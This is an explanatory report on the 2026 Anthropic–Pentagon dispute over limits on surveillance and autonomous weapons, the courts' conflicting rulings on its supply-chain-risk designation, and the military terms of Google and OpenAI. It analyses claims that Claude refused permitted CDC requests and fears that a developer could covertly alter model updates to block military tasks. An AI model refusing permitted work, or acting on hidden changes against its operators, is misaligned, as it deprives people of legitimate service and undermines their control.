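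Parnell and Amodei disagreed about the law partly because they meant different things by mass surveillance. Parnell could call it illegal if he meant, say, reading Americans' messages without a warrant. Amodei was worried about the bulk analysis of data that the government may lawfully buy, which a clause permitting all lawful uses would also permit. If the Pentagon had no interest in such work, accepting the ban would have made little practical difference to it. Its refusal gave Anthropic some reason to think that the wording mattered. However, the refusal also fits the Pentagon's stated principle that no supplier should have a veto, which would lead it to reject even a ban that didn't affect its plans.

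Michael set out the formal case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth had announced the designation. It contains the government's entire written rationale. Michael wrote that the risk had grown in the course of the negotiations, and he gave four reasons:

- Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon beyond what the law requires.
- It had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
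- It had used the talks for publicity and become increasingly hostile through the press.
- During active military operations, its leaders had questioned a use of Claude that their existing contract clearly allowed.

Michael later said that by an approval role he meant what Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December, which was that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic denies ever wanting any approval role in the Pentagon's decisions. Both accounts may describe the same offer, because a supplier would see an exceptions procedure as flexibility, while a commander who has to call a company during an operation would see it as a veto. The calls Michael described would have concerned only the two uses that the policy otherwise ruled out. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over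 operations.

According to Michael, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned an operation in a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the operation wrong or unlawful, or had some other concern. Anthropic took no steps to stop Claude's use in the operation, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Lin's order does not name the operation. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that cites Al Jazeera, reports that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but does not connect the raid with the executive's comment.

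Michael has since described broader restrictions than the two in the court record. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He may have meant the older policy, which did contain other restrictions, but Anthropic had offered to drop most of them.

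### A limit that existed only on paper

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs automatic safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and has customers agree to a usage policy. The automatic safeguards are much weaker in Claude Gov, where a monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

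For military work, the two limits were therefore only terms that users had accepted. Once Anthropic delivered a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. A deployed model does not change by itself. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic would have had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would have tested before the Pentagon approved it.

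The Pentagon at first feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. Michael gave this warning in his memorandum and repeated it to Lin's court on 17 March, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk that a future update might contain hidden changes. By the summer the government had conceded that access to deployed models was not its real concern. So at least part of the Pentagon's alarm came from believing that Anthropic had a power it lacked. The narrower concern about updates remained, and the appeals court gave it weight in September.

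These facts greatly limit what a refusal like Anthropic's can achieve. Anthropic could refuse to sign new terms and withhold its next model, but if someone at the Pentagon had used the existing model to compile files on Americans, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a news report. These limits were clear during the six-month phase-out, when the military still had the models despite its dispute with Anthropic.

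A developer can build a limit into the model itself. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Limits trained into a model are closer to Apple's encryption, which works whether or not the user is honest, but they are cruder because a model seldom has information about who is asking or why. A military customer that discovered such refusals in testing could reject the model.

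The written limit still had some value, because most officials try to follow the contracts they work under, and a government lawyer or a worried analyst can cite a written ban. But it does poorly on the five questions. Anthropic wrote the limit and could waive it at any time, and only the Pentagon was in a position to notice a breach. If there was a breach, Anthropic could have brought a contract claim or withdrawn, but its rivals were free to sell without the same terms.

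### The threat of the Defense Production Act

Hegseth threatened both to exclude Anthropic and to compel it under the Defense Production Act. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory" because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats Claude as essential to it.

Both could be true, since an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and dependence makes the distrust more worrying. But the remedies conflict, because exclusion would take Claude out of military systems and compulsion would keep it there. If Hegseth had truly feared that Anthropic might sabotage its models, forcing the company to keep supplying them would have been reckless, so Lin counted the threat of compulsion as evidence that the fear was not genuine.

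The measures of 27 February excluded Anthropic but also, to a degree, compelled it to keep working. Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk and, in the same post, said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Anthropic had already promised to help, so the threat was not tested.

Hegseth did not invoke the act, and no court has decided whether the government can use it to remove a supplier's terms on an AI model. An order under the act would have been easier to carry out than the one against Apple in 2016. The FBI needed Apple's engineers to write new software, whereas the Pentagon already had working copies of Claude and mainly wanted to remove two contract terms. Compulsion would have worked less well later, when the Pentagon needed an unwilling developer to train the next model.

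### What the refusal cost

Federal agencies started dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it runs for other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security followed within days, and the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

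Anthropic's private business also suffered. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about how being associated with it might affect them. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if fully in force, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients.

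Anthropic gave these estimates while trying to persuade a judge that it had suffered serious harm. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave that little weight because her preliminary injunction of 26 March had suspended the measures at issue. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

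Later events suggest that Anthropic could afford to refuse. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in what Adevărul describes as the largest stock market listing so far, although Anthropic still estimates its lost business in the billions. A developer that relied on defence contracts for most of its income could hardly have made the same choice.

The exclusion also turned out narrower than the one in Hegseth's post, which had forbidden military contractors "any commercial activity with Anthropic". According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin's court that the designation she was reviewing would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It said they could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told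 them not to. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors relying on Anthropic's models still face legal risk after the September ruling on the other designation.

The fate of the existing contracts is less clear. According to the appeals court's April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. The government later argued in Lin's court that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

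### Talks and Mythos

Lin concluded that the government had pursued a deal with Anthropic while publicly punishing it. On the morning of 4 March, two days after writing that the company posed an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice of its designation the same day.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is particularly good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it to government partners for defensive work. Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible cooperation on 17 April. News reports cited in Lin's order said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model.

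According to Freedom Bunker, Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" which the whole government was handling. The distinction has some logic, since searching for flaws in software is a different job from supporting troops in battle. But it is hard to reconcile with his memorandum, because a supplier that might secretly tamper with its models would be at least as dangerous inside the government's cyber defences.

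Not everyone in the government shared the Pentagon's view. In early September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Republican Senator Thom Tillis had called the Pentagon's conduct unprofessional in February. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the dispute showed the need for binding rules on AI in national security.

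### What changed at the Pentagon

The clearest change is in who supplies the Pentagon. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) cites the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that 90 per cent of the department's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by 10 September. In November Michael said that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". The change took months. CNBC reported that the military meanwhile used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran, even after the talks had collapsed. The refusal did not interrupt those operations, and Amodei had said that he did not want it to.

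The Pentagon's terms have changed little. Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy was still in force when Michael defended the exclusion in November. Parnell, a spokesman, said the military had no interest in the two banned uses, but the Pentagon can withdraw that statement at any time. One possible exception is OpenAI's Pentagon contracts, which the company says allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms are as firm as they sound, the Pentagon has accepted from OpenAI something close to what it rejected from Anthropic. There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether Anthropic's refusal made that easier.

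There is no sign that the refusal stopped anything the military was already doing. Lin's order records no instance of the Pentagon using Claude for either banned purpose, and Amodei said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two limits had never held up the military's use of its models. Anthropic knew only what the Pentagon and its contractors chose to share about that use.

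## The court rulings on Anthropic's exclusion

Hegseth relied on two statutes when he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and challenges under them go to different courts. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, is a 2011 military procurement law. Anthropic challenged its use, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted on social media, in an ordinary lawsuit before Judge Lin in California. The second, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Lawfare explains that this act allows an excluded supplier to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

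The two courts examined much the same events, but neither had to follow the other. Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation, which stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the appeals judges were reluctant to manage "how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out, the government therefore needed to win only one of the two cases to end Anthropic's Pentagon work.

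### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Section 3252 addresses the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, or maliciously add an unwanted function to it, in order to spy on it or degrade it. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to break into classified Pentagon networks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements.

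The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* sets out a similar list of acts in Section 4713, with slightly different wording.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts? | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Which acts count? | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
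| Is a bad motive required? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the D.C. Circuit majority |

Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it. Sabotage and malicious tampering are hostile acts, so on this view Congress meant hostile manipulation. This reading has some merit, because if any deliberate change to a product counted as manipulation, Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage. The opposite reading also has support in the text. "Maliciously" applies to only one item in the list, which suggests that Congress knew how to require malice, and in 2018 Congress chose "any person" although the older law said "an adversary".

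### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on almost all its claims. Her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rests on several independent grounds, so the government would have to defeat each one to reinstate all its actions.

She began with the First Amendment. A company that accuses the government of retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then has to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

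The government argued that no speech was at stake because the dispute was over a contract. Lin disagreed, because the Supreme Court has held that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern, and she thought the limits on military use of AI were such a matter. She found the motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's hostility in the press as having increased the risk.

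The government also said it would have found the same risk even if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin held that the government had not proved this. The two limits had been in place for two years while officials cleared and praised the company, and nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

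Courts apply a more lenient test when the government acts as an employer or a buyer, weighing its practical interests against the speaker's rights. Lin did not think the test applied, since a buyer has no power to forbid other companies from dealing with a supplier. Even if it did apply, she wrote, Anthropic would win, because the measures covered agencies with no role in national security and the government had no evidence that protecting military systems required measures that broad.

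Lin's second constitutional ground was the lack of prior notice. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must normally tell a company what it is accused of and let it respond before taking away a legal right. Anthropic had no right to a contract, but it had a right to be considered for federal work on the same terms as anyone else. It lost that right at the same time as officials publicly labelled it a danger to the country. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had ruled that this combination entitled Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company, to notice and a chance to reply.

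Urgency can excuse a lack of notice, but Lin found no urgency, because the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to deploy it. She also thought notice would have been useful, because Anthropic could have cleared up the misunderstanding behind Michael's main fear, that the company could disable Claude during an operation. Section 3252 does not itself require notice before a designation, but an agency that follows a statute must still obey the Constitution.

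Lin held that section 3252 is about covert acts and hacks. Michael had written that Anthropic's restrictive terms were enough to meet the definition because they would give it a veto over operations. Lin replied that Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She said that many suppliers could slip a hidden function into an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public. She reasoned that the statute's limits would mean nothing if the secretary could designate any supplier he found too arrogant or too difficult to trust.

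The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, as well as to state that none was available. He made the statement, but Lin found no discussion of any alternative in the Pentagon's records or in Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees. The obvious alternative was to end the contract in the ordinary way, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The government told Lin that this would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. But Michael had not made that point in his memorandum, and ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors that have been barred.

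Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who holds a different post, wrote this one while negotiating with Anthropic. He said that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but he did not say that the Pentagon had changed the rule. He finished the assessment one working day after Hegseth announced the result, which Lin took as a sign that the reasons came after the decision.

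Anthropic lost on one constitutional claim, that Trump had no authority to order every federal agency to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had mentioned the relevant procurement statutes only in passing, and under Supreme Court precedent a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether a president may order all agencies to drop a supplier for a lawful reason. She stopped the agencies from carrying out this order because it was retaliatory and came without notice. Anthropic also lost a narrower claim against five agencies, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because the evidence did not show that they had made a final decision to drop it.

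The permanent injunction that followed does not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI suppliers and can lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Trump nominated both. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush nominated, dissented.

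Katsas read "manipulate" as a neutral word. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, because this changes how the product works. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". In his view, the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), he called such manipulation a "certainty" and not merely a risk.

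This reading also let the majority avoid a direct conflict with Lin. Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, because section 3252 refers to an adversary and section 4713 does not.

The judges then considered whether Hegseth had enough evidence and found "ample support". Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed under its contracts. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory supply altered updates. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

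The background also included a question that an Anthropic executive reportedly asked about a military operation. RedState notes that Anthropic itself gave the court media reports that identified the operation as the capture of Maduro. Defence officials had afterwards wondered whether they could depend on Claude during operations.

The outcome owes much to judicial deference. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess the secretary's decision at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", which nobody disputes, but that is a reason to worry about every large AI model. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than similar models. If unpredictability alone could justify exclusion, the Pentagon would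 have no AI suppliers left, so the case for excluding Anthropic in particular has to rest on its willingness to restrict what Claude does.

The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measure would be enough, and it rejected Anthropic's claims under the First and Fifth Amendments. Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. A retaliation claim becomes harder to win once a court finds that an exclusion had ample support, because the government then has a plausible reason for acting that is unrelated to speech.

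On the question of notice, Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the majority upheld an immediate exclusion on urgent national security grounds. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, but Anthropic told the court that it did not receive the document until 19 March, ten days after it had sued. The company also pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to do so, which is odd if the situation was an emergency. The government could fairly answer that removing software from military systems during a war takes time, and that the danger of a bad update would grow the longer it waited to begin.

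In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA calls the ruling troubling and warns of uncertainty for contractors. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson had strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government. She had been on the panel that refused to suspend the designation in April, but that order did not decide whether the designation was lawful.

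Some descriptions of her dissent are unreliable. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the act's definition of a supply chain risk, which is what the majority held. She may have agreed with the majority on the definition and dissented on another issue, such as the lack of notice, but it is more likely that the summary is missing the word "not". Her opinion has no legal force unless the full court takes up the case and adopts her view.

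### Limits inside the model

The two courts differ most over what Anthropic does to its models. Lin found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract. The D.C. Circuit majority treated Anthropic's practice of training restrictions into Claude as the relevant conduct.

Each court's approach suited the question it had to decide. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic might commit sabotage, and an openly stated contract term is poor evidence of that. Katsas and Rao had to decide whether Anthropic might build an unwanted restriction into a future product. Anthropic clearly knows how to do this, since it trains its commercial models to refuse some requests, and it had told the Pentagon that it considered two kinds of use unacceptable.

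The majority's reasoning leaves a gap between Anthropic's ability to interfere with the Pentagon's operations and the likelihood that it would. Anthropic had supplied the military for about two years, and Lin found no evidence that it had tried to interfere or planned to. The refusals the government cited in her court were those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not in military work. The Pentagon's own tests offer some protection, although they may miss a restriction that appears only in rare circumstances.

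Read literally, the majority's definition covers much more than Anthropic. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons. If such training is manipulation whatever its purpose, any of these companies could meet the definition. The rest of the statute protects them by requiring the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. That protection is weak if courts defer to him on both points.

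The ruling therefore gives developers a reason not to train bans into their models. A trained ban is harder to evade than a contract term, but it would also give the Pentagon a better argument for exclusion. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers could now apply to domestic companies whose restrictions hinder the government.

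A military buyer still has a legitimate complaint. A system that stops working endangers the soldiers who rely on it, even if the supplier meant well. The Pentagon could address most of that concern by testing the model, requiring the supplier to disclose its restrictions, and buying elsewhere if it dislikes them. Lawfare similarly argues that the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor.

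### Criticism and refusal

The two rulings seem to fit a simple rule that a company may criticise the government as it likes but may lose its place as a supplier if it refuses the government's terms. People on both sides accept something like this. Lin said the Pentagon could buy from whomever it chose. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises her decision but agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on.

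The rule is hard to apply because a company that refuses usually has to explain why. Lin treated Anthropic's private explanations to the Pentagon as protected speech, along with its public statements. On that view, almost every refusal comes with some protected speech, and a court has to work out whether the refusal or the speech provoked the government.

Lin thought the government designated Anthropic because of its speech. In their April order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, the D.C. Circuit judges named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus. There is good evidence for both views. Hegseth's ultimatum on 24 February demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, not that it stop criticising anyone, and Amodei had argued publicly for AI safety for years without any such penalty. These facts suggest that Anthropic could have avoided the designation by signing a contract on Hegseth's terms.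 Lin answered that the government now says it fears hidden changes to the models whatever the contract allows, so signing would not have removed the supposed risk. But the government took this position in court months later, so it is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February.

Lin's view is stronger on the breadth of the punishment. Anthropic's refusal to drop two contract terms explains why the Pentagon would replace Claude, but not why the Treasury had to stop using it or why a company that sells boots to the army could not buy a Claude subscription for its accountants. The further the measures went beyond the disputed product, the more they looked like a penalty for something Anthropic had said.

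Exclusion under section 4713 is one of the difficult cases between a lost contract and a boycott. It covers the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work for the department. A government that wanted to punish a critic could use only this remedy and justify it with a memorandum about the product's reliability. Retaliation would then be much harder to prove than it was for Anthropic, whose opponents had announced their anger on social media.

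### What a supplier can lose by refusing

For now, the legal position depends on which penalty the government chooses.

| Penalty | Legal position |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon ends the contract or buys elsewhere | Lawful if it follows the ordinary procurement rules and is not retaliating for speech |
| The Pentagon bars the supplier's products from its systems and from contractors' work for it | Upheld under section 4713, subject to rehearing; unlawful under section 3252 in Anthropic's case |
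| The president orders every agency to stop using the products | Lin barred most of the agencies in the case from carrying out Trump's order, but left the question of presidential power open |
| The Pentagon forbids its contractors any business with the supplier | The government concedes that no statute allows this |
| The government compels the company to supply without its limits | Threatened under the Defense Production Act, but no court has ruled |

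Hegseth never withdrew his ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, even though his lawyers stopped defending it. Lin thought the ban could have done damage even without a legal basis, because the Pentagon has wide discretion over its contractors and could quietly pass over those that ignored it. Several law firms had warned clients to reconsider their ties with Anthropic. Some customers may leave before a court can strike down such an order.

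### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials backed the request in the brief described earlier, and the government opposed it on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed pro-executive rulings by smaller panels. Three cases are a small sample, and they do not show how often the court let such rulings stand.

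More than a dozen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic before the panel ruled, including 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, civil liberties organisations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The docket lists only one such brief for the government, from Thayer, who works at the America First Policy Institute. The number of briefs evidently did not sway Katsas and Rao, but the range of supporters shows that rival developers' staff and other government contractors expect the ruling to affect them too.

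In the California case, the government appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction on 2 April. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After Lin's final decision in August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal again. By 12 October there had been no further action in the case, according to The National Law Review.

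The government has less reason to hurry than Anthropic does. The section 4713 designation remains in force while the full D.C. Circuit considers the petition, so contractors still cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. An appeal in California could restore the section 3252 designation and the wider ban on federal use, but it could also lead the Ninth Circuit to endorse Lin's view that the government punished Anthropic for its speech.

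## Google's and OpenAI's military terms, and what the law itself forbids

Anthropic's main American competitors have agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose. Google and OpenAI say they still oppose mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, as Anthropic does. How far their opposition restrains the Pentagon depends on the wording of their contracts and on what American law already forbids.

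### Google from Project Maven to classified networks

In 2017 Google began supplying software to Project Maven, which helped analysts pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage. In the spring of 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the project, and some resigned. That June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Within days its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI Principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including technologies whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

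This voluntary commitment was narrower than people often remember. Pichai had written that Google would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training, and Google decided for itself what a technology's main purpose was. Memorandum's newsletter article *Google's Pentagon Pact & The End Of Big Tech Neutrality* describes the commitment more broadly, as a pledge never to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

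The protest changed Google's conduct but had little effect on the Pentagon's, because other contractors took over the work. Palantir, a data analysis company, later built Maven's main software.

Google deleted the list in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it, and needed nobody's consent to do so. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but it does not rule out any particular kind of product.

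On 27 April 2026, the Pentagon announced that it was adding two Gemini models to its internal AI portal (Salcedo, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, 2026). The same day, according to Tom's Hardware, Google amended its existing contract to make Gemini available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The military uses such networks for work including mission planning and weapons targeting (Reuters, *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, 2026).

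More than 560 Google employees published an open letter urging Pichai to refuse the deal, hours before news of it broke, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. That was far fewer than had objected in 2018, and this time the company went ahead.

Google still turns down some military projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reports, citing Bloomberg. Google can keep refusing to let its engineers work on a particular weapon, but under a general licence for Gemini, the Pentagon chooses each use.

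### OpenAI's agreement and its additions

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned military and warfare uses. The company then replaced that ban with a narrower one on developing weapons and harming people, and in 2025 it signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Classified work came later. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *All Lawful Use* recounts that on 27 February 2026, a few hours after the measures against Anthropic, Hegseth and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle to use OpenAI's models in place of Anthropic's.

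The next day OpenAI published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), together with three red lines. These prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for making high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. The contract itself permits "all lawful purposes" but adds conditions.

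Critics found the conditions vague. The Intercept (2026) reported that Altman responded by negotiating stricter terms, which OpenAI announced on 2 March. The new text forbids the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. That assurance does not appear in the contract language OpenAI has published.

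In a message to Anthropic's staff that leaked to the press, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater", meaning that its safeguards were largely for show. He later apologised for the message's tone. Anthropic had just lost this work to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge.

OpenAI argues nearly the reverse. It claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's, because other developers had weakened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters the company controls, and OpenAI staff with security clearances monitor the work. The company also opposed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer.

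Much less is public about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) lists it with OpenAI and Google as a supplier of models for classified use. Its contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI kept any limits of its own.

### Promises and restatements of law

A contract term can restrict a customer more than the law does, or it can repeat the law. A term that repeats the law still gives the supplier a contractual claim if the customer acts unlawfully, but it adds no restrictions where the law has none, which was Anthropic's original concern.

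| Term | What it adds to existing law | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on weapons (February) | Little: it covers only cases in which law or policy already requires human control | The Pentagon, which also writes the policy |
| OpenAI on private information (February) | Little: it refers back to existing surveillance law | The Pentagon's lawyers |
| OpenAI on surveillance (2 March) | A ban on deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data | The Pentagon, with some monitoring by OpenAI |
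| OpenAI on deployment | Cloud-only access and company-run safety filters | OpenAI |
| Google on surveillance and weapons, as reported | A shared statement about what should not happen | The Pentagon; Google reportedly has no veto |

The weapons clause provides that the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause permits the use. The published term on high-stakes decisions is limited in the same way, since it covers only decisions that already require a human's approval.

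OpenAI contends that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not widen what the Pentagon may do. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date, 25 January 2023, for the Pentagon directive requiring weapons testing, but the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. Other parts of the contract may settle the point, but OpenAI has not published them.

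The 2 March addition goes further. The Pentagon agreed that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and that this ban covers commercially acquired data. Officials may generally buy such data, so the clause forbids something the law allows and addresses the gap Amodei had described.

The clause has weak points. It opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, although the explicit mention of purchased data makes that reading strained. The word "intentionally" could exempt information about Americans that turns up in a search for someone else. "U.S. persons" is a legal term that covers citizens and permanent residents, so a student or tourist on a visa has less protection.

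Google's terms appear looser. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* describes an understanding that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Read literally, that condition could apply to both uses, which would allow mass surveillance if an official supervised it. A Google spokesperson used almost the same wording in a press statement.

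Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that his employer "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The Google contract is classified, and descriptions of it come largely from one report by The Information, so its wording could be firmer or weaker than reported.

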